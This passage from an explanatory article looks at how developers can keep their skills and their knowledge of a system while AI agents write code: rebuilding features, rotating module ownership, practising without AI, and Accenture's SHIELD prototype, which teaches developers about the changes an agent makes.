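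Storey also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, which now takes fairly little effort. Comparing the two versions could show developers which choices mattered. If they accept the new version without comparing the two, they will probably learn no more than they did from the old one.

With rotation, developers take turns owning or reviewing different parts of the system, so that more than one person knows each part. If each developer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a module that only one person understands has a 20% chance of losing its only expert. If two people understand it and their departures are independent, the chance of losing both is 4%. The real risk is probably higher, because a round of layoffs could remove both at once.

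Rotation gives work to people who are slower at it and may make more mistakes at first. Foucault and colleagues found almost no effect on quality from such moves, but they did not measure what the developers learned. Rotation will achieve little if each new owner has an agent do the work and never studies the module.

### Practice without AI

Some developers regularly write code without AI to keep their skills. In the conference discussion, one participant compared this to rules that require pilots to sometimes fly without autopilot. Others saw no point in doing what an AI could do for them, and the group did not settle the question.

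The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble with the thinking tasks than with flying by hand, so engineers may gain more from diagnosing a fault or planning a change than from typing routine code. Zechner advises people to write the architecture and main interfaces by hand, because these define the system as a whole. Willison agrees that developers need to slow down and think, but isn't convinced that writing by hand is the best way to do that.

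An afternoon of practice each week takes a tenth of an engineer's time, and some developers will resist it, as some did when METR tried to recruit them to work without AI. Teams could use simulated outages instead, though RAND doubted that submarine designers would keep their skills as well on invented projects as on real ones.

Without measurements of how quickly professional engineers lose their skills, it is hard to say how much practice would be enough.

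### Agents designed to teach

*Agents That Teach* describes SHIELD, a prototype from the consulting company Accenture that tries to teach developers while an agent does their work. The coding agent reports what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it is. Other agents pick out ideas the developer may not know and queue a question about them for the developer. If the answer shows a gap in understanding, SHIELD prepares a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has learned it.

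In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a program that resends failed payment messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that senders don't all retry at once. SHIELD then prompts the developer to explain the idea behind this change.

Developers can answer SHIELD when they like, so it doesn't interrupt their work, but they can also ignore it. It takes some of their time and uses additional AI processing. It may miss gaps in their understanding, because it can start by assuming that developers understand every concept in code they wrote themselves. The lessons depend on the coding agent reporting its reasons accurately.

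Accenture's researchers report promising feedback from demonstrations inside the company, but had not yet run their planned user studies. SHIELD also favours ideas that developers can use elsewhere, so it may improve their domain expertise more than their understanding of the system. A developer could learn why payment messages need a random delay and still not know which of the company's other programs depend on those messages.
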